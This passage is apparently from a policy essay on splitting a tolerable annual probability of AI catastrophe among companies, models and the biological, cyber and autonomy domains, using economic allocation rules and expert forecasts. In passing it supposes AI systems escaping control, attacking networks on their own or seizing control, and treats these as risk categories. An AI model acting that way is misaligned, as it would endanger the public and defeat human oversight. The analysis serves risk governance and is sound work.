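Even a treaty that every government signed would cover people who had never agreed to the risk, such as children, citizens of states that do not consult them, and future generations, who could lose their chance to exist. Koessler and colleagues note that the consent of the people affected can be a criterion for accepting a risk, and that numerical limits tend to put general welfare ahead of individual liberty. Someone who puts liberty first may hold that no majority can consent to a risk to another person's life. Applied strictly, this principle would give each of the world's eight billion people a veto over every advanced model. It would also rule out aviation and nuclear power, because they put bystanders at risk.

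A common reply is that declining to set a number also accepts some risk. Koessler and colleagues write that a company "necessarily" accepts some risk when it decides whether to train or release a model. Releasing a model might, for example, mean accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon. If no public body sets a limit, companies still make these decisions, and the people exposed to the risk have no stated figure to challenge. A ban would also leave some risk, because some developers might evade it.

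This reply does not establish that any particular body has the right to choose the level, or that the level may be high. Someone who thinks no institution can consent for everyone can still consistently demand the lowest achievable risk. While the risk is far above the total, that person and a regulator with a numerical limit would both call for large reductions. They would disagree once the risk reached the limit, because the regulator could then let companies stop reducing it.

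## By what rule should the shares be set?

Once a government has chosen a total risk tolerance, it needs a rule for dividing that total among the sources of risk. The table lists five rules. R is the total and N is the number of sources.

| Rule | A source's share |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | R / N |
| Size or output | R × its output / everyone's output |
| Present risk | R × its present risk / everyone's present risk |
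| Benefit | R × its benefit / everyone's benefit |
| Marginal cost | The share at which removing one more unit of risk costs it as much as it costs every other source |

Equal shares require only a count of the sources, so companies have no measurements to dispute. The British regulators of Concorde split their limit equally for a similar practical reason. But the result depends on what counts as one source. If each company counts as one, a company that splits in two receives two shares, and a tiny company receives as much as the largest.

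Setting shares by size removes the advantage of splitting, because two halves together receive what the whole would have received. This rule suits activities in which danger grows with output, such as carrying a chemical by lorry. It works less well when output is a poor guide to danger, because a careful company and a careless one with the same sales would receive the same share.

If shares follow present risk, every source must cut its risk by the same percentage. Existing companies may find this equal treatment easy to accept, but it rewards the most dangerous of them. Suppose that one company imposes a yearly risk of 900 per million and another, which has already spent heavily on safety, imposes 100. If the total allowed is 100 per million, the first receives 90 and the second 10. The safer company must then cut its risk further, although it has already made the cheapest cuts, and a newcomer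 receives nothing. A company that expects this rule also has a reason to delay safety work until the regulator has measured its present risk.

Society tolerates some catastrophic risk from AI for the sake of its benefits, which is a reason to set shares by benefit. On this rule, a system that helps develop medicines has a better claim to a share than one that writes advertisements. But benefits overlap. If two products do nearly the same job, users would lose little if one disappeared, yet each company could claim the full value of the service. A very useful system may also be cheap to make safe, in which case it does not need a large share.

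### The cheapest way to meet a total

The marginal-cost rule is the answer to a minimisation problem. Let C₁(r₁) be what the first source must spend each year to keep its risk down to r₁, and likewise for the others. These costs can include benefits that people lose when a company restricts or withdraws a product. The regulator wants the smallest possible value of

C₁(r₁) + C₂(r₂) + … + C_N(r_N), subject to r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N = R

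The standard method is to add λ × (r₁ + … + r_N − R) to the total cost and set the derivative with respect to each share to zero. For every source this gives

−C′(r) = λ

The left side is the marginal cost of reducing risk, and λ is the same for all sources. If one source could remove a unit of risk for £1 million and another for £10 million, the regulator could tighten the first limit by a unit, loosen the second by a unit, and save £9 million without changing the total risk. The regulator can keep saving money this way until the marginal costs are equal.

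Suppose that three sources have costs of 1/r, 4/r and 25/r and that the total is 1, in arbitrary units.

1. Their marginal costs are 1/r², 4/r² and 25/r².
2. Setting each equal to λ gives shares of 1/√λ, 2/√λ and 5/√λ.
3. The shares must add up to 1, so √λ is 8 and the shares are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8.
4. The costs are 8, 16 and 40, which add up to 64.

Equal shares of 1/3 would cost 3, 12 and 75, for a total of 90, about 41% more for the same total risk. The third source's marginal cost would be 225 and the first's 9.

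Setting shares by size can give the same answer as the marginal-cost rule. Suppose the three sources have one, two and five identical machines, and limiting one machine's risk to r costs 1/r. If the five-machine source has a share of r, each machine gets r/5 and costs 5/r, so all five cost 25/r. With the same share, the two-machine source costs 4/r. The total cost is therefore lowest when shares are proportional to the number of machines, as long as the machines are alike.

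The calculation assumes that each further reduction at a source costs more than the last. If closing a source would cost less than improving it, the regulator also has to include the cost of closing it in the comparison.

The rule's main fault is that the regulator must know every source's costs, which the companies know better and have reason to exaggerate. If the company responsible for the first source in the example convinced the regulator that the source's costs were 25/r instead of 1/r, the source's share would rise from 1/8 to 5/12. The company's spending would fall from 8 to 2.4, but total spending would rise from 64 to 86.4, nearly as much as under equal shares.

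### Jongejan's argument against uniform limits

Jongejan argues that the Dutch government should ideally divide its national limit by marginal cost, and that pressing for the same societal criterion everywhere is "to confuse equity and efficiency". In his view, societal criteria exist to balance the harm from large accidents against the cost of preventing them. A plant owner and a neighbour might agree on a level of safety that suited them both, but an accident would also distress people elsewhere who had no say in the agreement. A societal limit accounts for their concern. It can do so without being the same for every plant, and it should be looser where safety is unusually expensive.

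Jongejan accepts that estimating marginal costs for every plant could be too complicated. As a fallback, he suggests dividing the limit by the quantity of hazardous material at each site or on each route. Because some materials are more dangerous than others, he divides each quantity by the threshold for that material in the European Union's directive on major accidents:

normalised quantity = sum of (tonnes per year / threshold in tonnes)

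The thresholds are 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and 25 tonnes for chlorine, so a tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of LPG. Jongejan applies the method to six fictitious road routes.

| Route | Share of the total | Normalised quantity | Chlorine (thousand tonnes a year) | LPG (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1,450 | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 28% | 1,150 | 5 | 190 |
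| 3 | 21% | 850 | None | 170 |
| 4 | 7% | 275 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 5% | 200 | None | 40 |
| 6 | 4% | 150 | None | 30 |

His national limit line for road transport is 1.5 / N², where N is now the number of deaths. Route 1 receives 36% of it, or 0.54 / N², whereas an equal split would give every route 0.25 / N². Route 4 carries less material than route 6 but receives almost twice the share because some of its load is chlorine.

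Jongejan suggests a regulator could simplify further by sorting the routes into two classes, with limits of about 0.3 / N² and 0.05 / N². If the three busiest routes were in the first class and the rest in the second, the limits would add up to 1.05 / N², leaving 30% of the national limit unused.

He concedes that the method lacks scientific rigour and offers it mainly to stimulate debate. The quantity of material carried on a route does not directly measure the cost of making that route safer. A road through empty country and a road through a city would receive the same share if they carried the same load.

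### Does it matter who lives next door?

People often object that unequal shares are unfair to those who live near the sources with larger shares. In the three-source example, neighbours of the third source could face five times the risk of neighbours of the first, only because their local plant is expensive to improve.

A limit on individual risk can answer much of this objection. Jongejan argues that such a limit can be justified even if the only goal is to maximise total welfare, because people may dislike being singled out for danger so much that the distress of a heavily exposed few outweighs the savings to everyone else. Protecting neighbours need not cost much. If the third source in the example were limited to a risk of 1/2, the cheapest shares would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The total cost would rise from 64 to 68, still far below the 90 for equal shares.

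The objection is much weaker when a catastrophe would reach everyone. Each person's danger then depends on the total, so moving part of it from one company to another makes nobody more or less safe. Some people would still suffer more than others, for example in countries with poor hospitals, but that would be true whichever company caused the disaster. The objection remains strong for smaller events, such as an attack on one region's power grid, if the shares affect which region is at risk.

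Fairness between companies is harder to dismiss. In the example, switching from equal shares to the shares with the lowest total cost raises the first source's costs from 3 to 8 and lowers the third's from 75 to 40. If the two are competitors, the first has to spend more to reduce its rival's costs.

But the company that reduces its risk need not be the one that pays. According to Jongejan, the regular transport of chlorine by rail in the Netherlands ended in 2006, after the government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million to relocate its chlorine production. Companies could also pay one another to reduce risk.

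### Trading permits to impose risk

Under a system of tradable risk permits, the regulator issues enough permits to add up to the total. Each company must hold enough to cover its own risk and may buy or sell the rest. Suppose the three sources each start with 1/3 of the permits. The third source would gain by buying at any price below 225 per unit of risk, and the first would gain by selling at any price above 9. The sources keep trading until their marginal costs are equal, at a price of 64.

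By then the first source has sold 5/24 and the second 2/24, and the third has bought all 7/24. If every permit changed hands at 64, the third would pay about 18.7 and save 35 on safety. The first would receive about 13.3 and spend 5 more on safety, and the second would receive about 5.3 and spend 4 more. All three would be better off, and the regulator would not have needed to know their costs.

Economists have proposed such permits for several dangers. Söllner (1999), in *Environmental Health Risks and Tradable Health Risk Permits*, suggested a single system for all pollutants that damage health, with permits counted in statistical deaths. He saw it as an advantage that a government would have to decide clearly how many such deaths to accept. Dean, in *Marketable risk permits for natural disaster mitigation*, proposed permits for building safety. The owners who would pay most under a stricter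 local building code have the strongest reason to take part in the debate over it, and Dean argued that they often defeat good proposals, so no buildings become safer.

*The Economics of Land Use Planning* (Kemball, McNally and Milne, 2008) worked out a version of permit trading for the land around chemical plants and fuel depots. Its authors were analysts at the safety regulator HSE but wrote in their own names. A new housing estate beside a depot increases the number of people an explosion could kill, so the developer would need permits. The developer could buy them from that depot or from another site in the country, or pay the depot to create new ones by making a permanent safety improvement. Each site would also have a maximum, and once a site reached it, the developer could only get permits by paying for such an improvement there. Operators would therefore have a reason to reduce risk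 further than the law requires.

The most serious practical obstacle is measuring risk. Kemball and colleagues based their scheme on systems such as carbon trading, but carbon emissions are far easier to measure than the risk of a rare disaster. They give the example of Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005. Before the accident, nobody had considered a vapour cloud explosion there a credible worst case. Under a permit system, the risk at Buncefield would have been underestimated, and the depot could have sold permits it needed. Trading could make such errors worse, because companies that underestimate their own risk will appear to have the most permits to spare.

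Enforcement depends on companies having something to lose. *Bankruptcy risk and the performance of tradable permit markets* shows that when some firms may go bankrupt, permits do not go where they are most useful, and their final distribution depends on who held them at first. This problem would be acute for catastrophic risk. A company that caused millions of deaths could not pay the damages, so the threat of a later fine would do little to make it buy enough permits beforehand.

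Some people also object to any sale of a right to endanger others. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *Joanne Linnerooth-Bayer looks at whether risk can be traded globally*, recalls a 1992 memorandum in which Lawrence Summers, then an economist at the World Bank, argued that rich countries could pay poor ones to take their hazardous waste. She explains that, to an economist, such a trade can benefit both sides if the receiving country understands the risk, consents to it, has adequate infrastructure and receives enough compensation. Others may still find it wrong. Jongejan cites American research in which offers of compensation for nuclear waste sites sometimes increased local opposition because people saw the offers as bribes.

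Permits to risk a global catastrophe would not meet even the economist's conditions. The buyer would pay another company, while the people at risk would receive nothing and would not have consented to the risk. The government could auction the permits and spend the proceeds on the public, but this would only compensate people, not obtain their consent. However, a regulator that gives companies fixed shares also permits them to impose risk, without charging them anything. Someone who objects to the permission itself has as much reason to oppose fixed shares as to oppose trading.

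### Offsetting one risk against another

The principle "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) lets a single operator make similar exchanges among its own risks, as long as it matches any increase with reductions elsewhere. *How Smart Are Our Motorways?* (Ridgway, 2020) traces the principle from French railways to British railways and then to English motorways.

The motorway authority used it to justify turning the hard shoulder, the roadside emergency lane, into an ordinary lane. A driver whose car broke down might then have to stop in moving traffic. Variable speed limits, camera coverage and other controls were supposed to save at least as many people as this change harmed. Highways England's *Smart motorways all lane running GD04 assessment report* (2015) found that 11 of the 17 worst existing hazards would become less dangerous. Two would become more dangerous, including vehicles stopping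 in a traffic lane at quiet times, and vehicles pulling out of emergency refuges would create one serious new hazard. Overall, it calculated an 18% reduction in risk. The standard it followed also required that the risk remain tolerable for any group made worse off.

Ridgway, a retired consultant who worked on motorway control systems, considers such offsets ethically dubious. He argues that a carmaker that added airbags could not use them as an excuse to remove a system that controls engine fires. The speed controls could also have been installed on a motorway that kept its hard shoulder, which would have been safer still. Offsetting made the less safe option look acceptable because the authority compared it with an ordinary motorway, which had a hard shoulder but no speed controls. Ridgway adds that bereaved families will not accept a death on the grounds that the same scheme probably saved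 someone else.

The two sides of the calculation also rested on different kinds of evidence. According to Ridgway, accident statistics from earlier roads showed what speed controls could achieve, but the authority had to use a theoretical model to estimate the danger of losing the hard shoulder. The government cancelled plans for new smart motorways in April 2023 because of costs and drivers' lack of confidence, according to National Highways. The cancellation shows that a favourable total may not be enough to win public acceptance, though it does not show that the estimate was wrong.

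GALE is also limited as a way of dividing a total because it compares the new total with the old one rather than with what society is willing to accept. If the present risk from AI is ten times too high, it could stay that high even if every company satisfied GALE. The principle is better suited to deciding whether a company may rearrange its risks within a share that a regulator has already set.

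### Sharing out risks that depend on one another

The rules so far assume that the risks from each source add up to the total. When sources depend on one another, a regulator must first decide how much of the total to attribute to each. Banks and insurers have the same problem when they hold capital against losses. A common solution is Euler allocation, named after a theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler.

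The method needs a measure of total risk that doubles when every source doubles in scale. As *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) explains, the measure must also be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly. Let x₁ to x_N be the scales of the sources and T the total risk. If every source grows by a factor t, then

T(t·x₁, …, t·x_N) = t·T(x₁, …, x_N)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives

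x₁·∂T/∂x₁ + … + x_N·∂T/∂x_N = T

Each term on the left is one source's contribution, which is its scale multiplied by how fast the total rises as that source grows. The contributions sum exactly to the total.

For example, suppose yearly deaths at each of three plants have a standard deviation of 10. The first two plants always have accidents together, and the third is independent of them. The first two have a joint standard deviation of 20, so the standard deviation for all three is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4. When risk is measured by standard deviation, a plant's Euler contribution is its covariance with the total, divided by the standard deviation of the total. The first two plants contribute 8.9 each and the third contributes 4.5. A regulator that assessed each plant alone would find the same risk at all three.

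*On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula (2018)* lists several rival methods. The "haircut" method divides the total in proportion to each source's risk on its own, which gives each plant about 7.5. This conflicts with the "no undercut" fairness condition, that no group should be assigned more than it would be if it stood alone. The first and third plants would together be assigned 14.9, which is more than their joint standard deviation of 14.1, whereas their Euler contributions add up to 13.4. The "marginal" method assigns each source the difference between the total with it and the total without it. The three plants would then get 8.2, 8.2 and 2.4, leaving about 3.6 of the total unassigned.

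The Euler method also has theoretical support. *Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework* reports that Denault derived it from game theory in 2001. In 2005, Kalkbrener showed that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only method compatible with an axiom about diversification.

The Dutch national criterion could be divided in this way, because E + k·σ doubles if every possible death toll doubles. Each site's share would be its own expected deaths plus k times its contribution to σ. Dike rings that the same storm could flood would then use more of the national limit than equally dangerous ones that flood independently.

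Euler allocation measures how much each source contributes to the total risk, but it does not determine which source should make the next reduction. To decide that, the regulator should compare what each source must spend to lower the total by one unit, which can exceed the cost of lowering its own risk by one unit. If half of a source's risk comes from events that another source would cause anyway, each unit it removes lowers the total by only half a unit, so lowering the total by one unit costs twice as much as lowering the source's own risk by one unit.

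The method would be difficult to apply to the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. In the earlier example of five developers with a 10% risk each, doubling every risk would less than double the total, raising it from 41% to 67%. This error is small when the risks are small. A greater difficulty is that company frameworks sort models into a few levels, so there is no smooth measure to differentiate. *Euler Allocation*, an unsigned web proposal to use the method for AI, acknowledges this problem with Anthropic's safety levels.

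The marginal method also fails when models are perfect substitutes. If an attacker could use any of 40 equally capable models, removing one would not lower the risk, so the method would assign every model a share of zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead adds the models one at a time and averages the risk each contributes over every possible order. The first model contributes all the risk and the others none, so each is assigned one-fortieth. These shares do sum to the total. But when the models differ, a regulator may have to estimate the risk of every possible combination, and 40 models have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

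## How could the total be divided among biological, cyber and autonomy risks?

Dividing the total among the three domains requires a common unit of harm, and they don't have one. Analysts usually measure cyber harm in money and biological harm in deaths. Campos and colleagues, for instance, suggest thresholds in economic damage for the former and in casualties for the latter. Harm from loss of control is harder to measure because it may have no upper bound. An AI system that nobody could stop might cause a long power cut, or it might end human life, in which case the loss would also include all future generations.

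### Three ways to compare unlike harms

A regulator could convert every harm to one scale by putting a dollar value on a death. Several published figures imply such a value by equating deaths with damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard of AI risk forecasts that treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion.

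Other sources count an event if it passes either a death threshold or a damage threshold, without claiming that the two are equally bad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey question about events that kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

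The table applies each implied price to the same two harms. The first is an estimated 12,000 extra deaths a year from AI-enabled bioterrorism. The second is $24 billion a year in extra cybercrime losses, which is how much higher experts expect losses reported to the FBI to be by 2031 if AI progress is rapid rather than slow.

| Source of the price | Dollars per death | Cyber's share of the combined harm |
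|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey question | 2 billion | 0.1% |
| SB 53 | 20 million | 9% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 8 million | 19% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | 2.2 million | 48% |
| MIT | 100,000 | 95% |

The prices used for conversion differ by a factor of 20,000, enough to change cyber from a negligible part of the total risk to nearly all of it. Conversion also fails for loss of control, because if the harm has no upper bound, even a tiny chance of extinction could use up the whole risk budget.

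Alternatively, each domain could have its own limit line in its own unit. The biological line would limit how often epidemics kill more than a given number of people, and the cyber line would limit how often attacks cost more than a given sum. This would avoid putting a price on a death, but the lines could not be added together, so the regulator would have no total. Separate lines would also understate events that cause more than one kind of harm. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed 20,000 people in hospitals might stay within both lines, because each would count only part of the harm. A line for loss of control would still need a cut-off.

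Campos and colleagues' fallback, a limit on the probability of a described scenario, avoids some of these problems. The probabilities of an epidemic, a grid failure and an AI takeover can be added without converting each harm into money, as long as the scenarios don't overlap. But this method ignores differences in severity that the description doesn't capture. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100 million, and one that kills 90,000 may not count at all. The regulator also has to choose scenarios of roughly equal gravity, which again requires putting a monetary value on a death, though only once, when somebody writes the descriptions.

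### Current estimates for each domain

The main evidence on biological risk is expert judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Those abilities would therefore add 1.2 percentage points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts thought that two safeguards together could bring the risk back close to the baseline.

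*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase using a simple model of lone attackers, based on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped with planning attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 12,000 extra deaths a year imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

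The two increases are close, but one covers all human-caused epidemics and the other only lone attackers. Both depend on AI having the stated abilities. The risk without AI is also uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, a 23-fold range.

For cyber risk, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of particular kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

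expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the quantities multiply, small improvements compound. If AI raised each of the four by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double.

The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. To cover the other scenarios, the researchers also had a language model answer in the role of five different experts. A simulation drew repeatedly from the ranges of these estimates to produce a spread of possible losses.

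The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI has also become much better at hacking since late 2025, so a better guide to the present is probably their results for a system that can solve all the benchmark tasks, which show higher and more uncertain losses.

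A yearly loss in dollars cannot measure a share of a catastrophe budget because, like expected deaths, it does not distinguish many small events from one rare, enormous one. The models also mostly cover familiar crimes, for which there is at least some data.

Loss of control has no past cases to count, so forecasters estimate the probability of the outcome directly. AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the median chance that AI would be the immediate cause of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts surveyed in May and June gave a 2% chance by 2050.

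Much of the uncertainty is about how fast AI will progress. In the same human survey, the median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. These questions also don't isolate loss of control, since a war fought with AI weapons might count. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year is a thousand times AIRO's figure for the same length of time, though a takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity.

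The biological estimate thus describes an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the cyber estimate a yearly sum of money, and the autonomy estimate the death of at least 800 million people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which runs every week, comes closest to a common scale. It applies thresholds in deaths or equivalent damage to epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. But its forecasts concern cumulative harm, so many small incidents could reach a threshold without any single catastrophe.

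### One path, two domains

Adding up the risks from each domain can count the same catastrophe twice. In the MIT survey, for example, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. But one category covers AI with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development, hacking and misalignment, and another covers the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, so an AI-designed pathogen could belong to both. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, so the combined chance could be anywhere from about that level to near certainty.

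Two paths to harm are particularly hard to classify as biological, cyber or autonomy risk. An AI system acting on its own might attack computer networks, in which case an autonomy failure would cause cyber harm. Or a thief might hack into a company, steal a model and use it to make a pathogen, in which case a cyberattack would lead to an epidemic. The table uses invented chances per million per year and assumes that no two paths occur together.

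| Path | Chance | Domain by first cause | Domain by final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to make a pathogen | 200 | Biological | Biological |
| Someone uses a model to attack networks | 300 | Cyber | Cyber |
| An AI system seizes control by other means | 250 | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| An AI system attacks networks on its own | 50 | Autonomy | Cyber |
| A thief steals a model to make a pathogen | 100 | Cyber | Biological |

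The true total is 900. If the assessors for each domain include every path that touches it, they will report 300 for biological risk, 450 for cyber and 300 for autonomy, which makes 1,050. If they each leave out the paths that involve more than one domain, expecting another group to count them, the total falls to 750. Assigning each path to the domain of its first cause gives 200 for biological risk, 400 for cyber and 300 for autonomy. Assigning it to the domain of its final harm gives 300, 350 and 250. Both rules count each path once, so both add up to 900.

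Final harm is easier to observe, and classifying risks by it suits the epidemic forecasts, which count deaths however the attacker got the model. But a biological attack would then count against the biological share even if the attacker was able to steal the model because of a company's poor computer security. Very little risk might also be left in the autonomy domain, because many of the obvious ways for an AI system that escaped control to do damage involve weapons or cyberattacks.

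Counting a risk under its first cause assigns it to the people who could have stopped it earliest, but they can dispute which cause came first. If someone stole a model and used it to design a pathogen, the company might blame the thief, while the victims might blame the company for building a model that could design pathogens. After some disasters, investigators might never learn whether an AI system had acted alone or on somebody's orders.

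Dividing a budget by first cause seems better than dividing it by final harm, because a share should give someone a reason to reduce the risk. A regulator could keep one list of paths and label each with its first cause and its final harm, using the first to set shares and the second to compare risks with statistics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces paths from hazard to harm, which could support such a list. The regulator would need a similar rule for what counts as AI risk at all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's human survey, some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it.

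### Safeguards that work in several domains

Better protection against theft keeps a model away from both bioterrorists and hackers, and may also stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. If a regulator set each domain's share of the total one at a time, companies could overlook measures like this that reduce risk in several domains.

To apply the marginal-cost rule properly, the regulator has to compare a safeguard's cost with all the risk it removes, across every domain, which means setting all the shares together. Suppose a company must reduce biological risk by 20 per million, cyber risk by 20 and autonomy risk by 10. Measures that help in only one domain cost $300,000 for each one-per-million reduction, so the three reductions would cost $6 million, $6 million and $3 million. Better security would achieve all three for $10 million. A manager responsible for a single domain would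 reject it because that domain's own measures cost less, but the three managers would then spend $15 million in total.

Risks in the three domains also tend to rise together. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI abilities usually improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their quantities as independent. A risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes. If a general improvement in AI raises risk in all three domains, all three could exceed their shares in the same year, and a regulator could not rely on unused tolerance in one domain to offset an excess in another.

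### A reserve for what nobody has listed

Dividing the total among only these three domains would leave out other catastrophes. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how AI might cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, their most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An infrastructure error might involve no attacker and no AI system that had escaped control, so it would fit none of the three domains.

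Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models cover only selected scenarios within a domain, so many of them give only lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it cannot show that a risk is below a limit. Coverage is incomplete even for cyber risk, which has established lists of attack methods, and it is worse for loss of control. No one has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete.

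Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing to find paths to harm that earlier lists could miss. For example, assessors might check what a model learned about biology in training, but a model that can read very long documents could learn dangerous material while someone is using it.

The regulator should therefore keep back part of the total. If the listed scenarios account for four-fifths of the real risk, the regulator can allocate them at most 800 of every 1,000 units. If they account for half, the limit is 500. The reserve covers risk that probably exists already, so companies cannot claim it as spare room. When researchers discover a new path, the regulator can move the corresponding amount from the reserve to the right domain. Future releases and interactions between models would need separate allowances.

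### Splitting one in a thousand

Suppose that a government accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 per million, that AI causes a catastrophe with at least 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. It keeps a quarter of this in reserve, which leaves 750 per million to divide. If the yearly cost of holding a domain to its share is inversely proportional to that share, and is $1 billion for any domain at 250 per million, the cheapest division gives biological, cyber and autonomy risks 250 per million each.

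If autonomy risk proves 16 times as expensive to control as biological or cyber risk, the marginal-cost rule implies that the biological, cyber and autonomy shares should be proportional to the square roots of their costs, a ratio of 1:1:4.

| | Equal costs | Autonomy 16 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 250 | 125 |
| Cyber | 250 | 125 |
| Autonomy | 250 | 500 |
| Reserve | 250 | 250 |
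| Total per million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost | $3 billion | $12 billion |

Keeping the equal shares would cost $18 billion a year, so the new division saves a third. But companies must now halve their biological and cyber risk because autonomy risk has turned out to be hard to reduce. The government may also be tempted to divide all 1,000 among the three domains, leaving no reserve. That would cut the yearly cost to $9 billion, but the extra saving would come from ignoring the unlisted risks, which would remain.

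The new division also gives the largest share to the domain with the worst possible outcomes, because the budget counts every catastrophe equally. A government could instead give each domain a severity weight and limit the weighted sum. The shares that minimize total cost would then be proportional to √(cost / weight). If an autonomy catastrophe counted as 16 times as bad as the others, its higher weight would cancel its higher cost, and all three domains would have the same permitted probability, about 42 per million each if the weighted limit stayed at 750.

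Current estimates exceed these shares or can't be compared with them. AI might add 1.2 percentage points to epidemic risk, which is 12,000 per million, or 48 times the equal share. The two proposed safeguards might remove nearly all of this added risk, but "close to the baseline" is too vague for a budget this small, because a remainder of 0.1 percentage points would use up the entire budget of 1,000 per million.

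AIRO's forecast for the next 12 months is 100 per million, which is within the autonomy share. However, it covers only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Its forecast for 2030 implies an average of about 1,400 per million per year in the later years. For cyber risk, a regulator would first need estimates of rare, extreme attacks to set beside the estimates of ordinary yearly losses.

### Should one bad domain condemn a model?

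Domain shares could also apply to single models, either as guidelines or as binding limits. Suppose a model may add at most 30 per million in total, with a guideline of 10 in each domain. A new model adds 18 in biology, 4 in cyber and 3 in autonomy, for a total of 25. It passes if only the total is binding, but fails if the 10 in each domain is binding too.

The case for letting the model pass is that a death counts the same whether a pathogen or a failed power grid causes it. If society has chosen a total, the way to meet it that gives up the fewest benefits may include models that are riskier in one domain and safer in others. For example, a system for developing vaccines may have most of its dangers and most of its benefits in biology. Whether a model is rejected for exceeding one domain's guideline also depends on how finely the domains are divided. The MIT survey puts cyberattacks and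 biological weapons in one category, where this model's 22 would be compared with a combined guideline of 20. If a regulator split biology into viruses and bacteria, with a guideline of 10 for each, the same model could pass with 9 in each.

Supporters of a veto can reply that the harms are not interchangeable. Jackson and colleagues note that international bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable, whatever the benefits elsewhere. A limit on the total alone would also let many models concentrate their risk in the same domain. If 30 models each added a separate biological risk of 18 per million, together they would add 540 per million, more than twice the equal share.

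A more practical reason for a veto is that the risks are hard to measure. The model passes only because its cyber and autonomy figures are low, and those may be low because testers have missed something. If its autonomy risk were really 10, the total would be 32 and the model should have failed. English motorway planners took a similar chance when they offset a modelled danger against better-documented savings. Trade-offs between domains would be easier to defend if estimates were accurate to within a few units, but today's estimates of autonomy risk can differ by a factor of a thousand.

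A regulator could combine the two answers by limiting the total and also setting a hard ceiling for each domain, somewhat above the guideline. With a ceiling of 15, the model would fail because of its biological risk, but a vaccine system with 14 in biology and little risk elsewhere could go ahead. Jackson and colleagues describe a related proposal to demand firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events and use probabilities for the rest. The regulator could raise or lower the ceilings as estimates improved.

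## How could the total be divided among models and developers?

A regulator could give a share of the total to each release, each family of related models or each company, or it could keep one account for the whole industry. A share for each company seems the most workable, provided it covers everything the company runs, including models it uses only internally. But whichever unit the regulator chooses, the shares are hard to add up because AI models, unlike chemical plants, are not separate sources of danger.

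### Release, family, company or industry?

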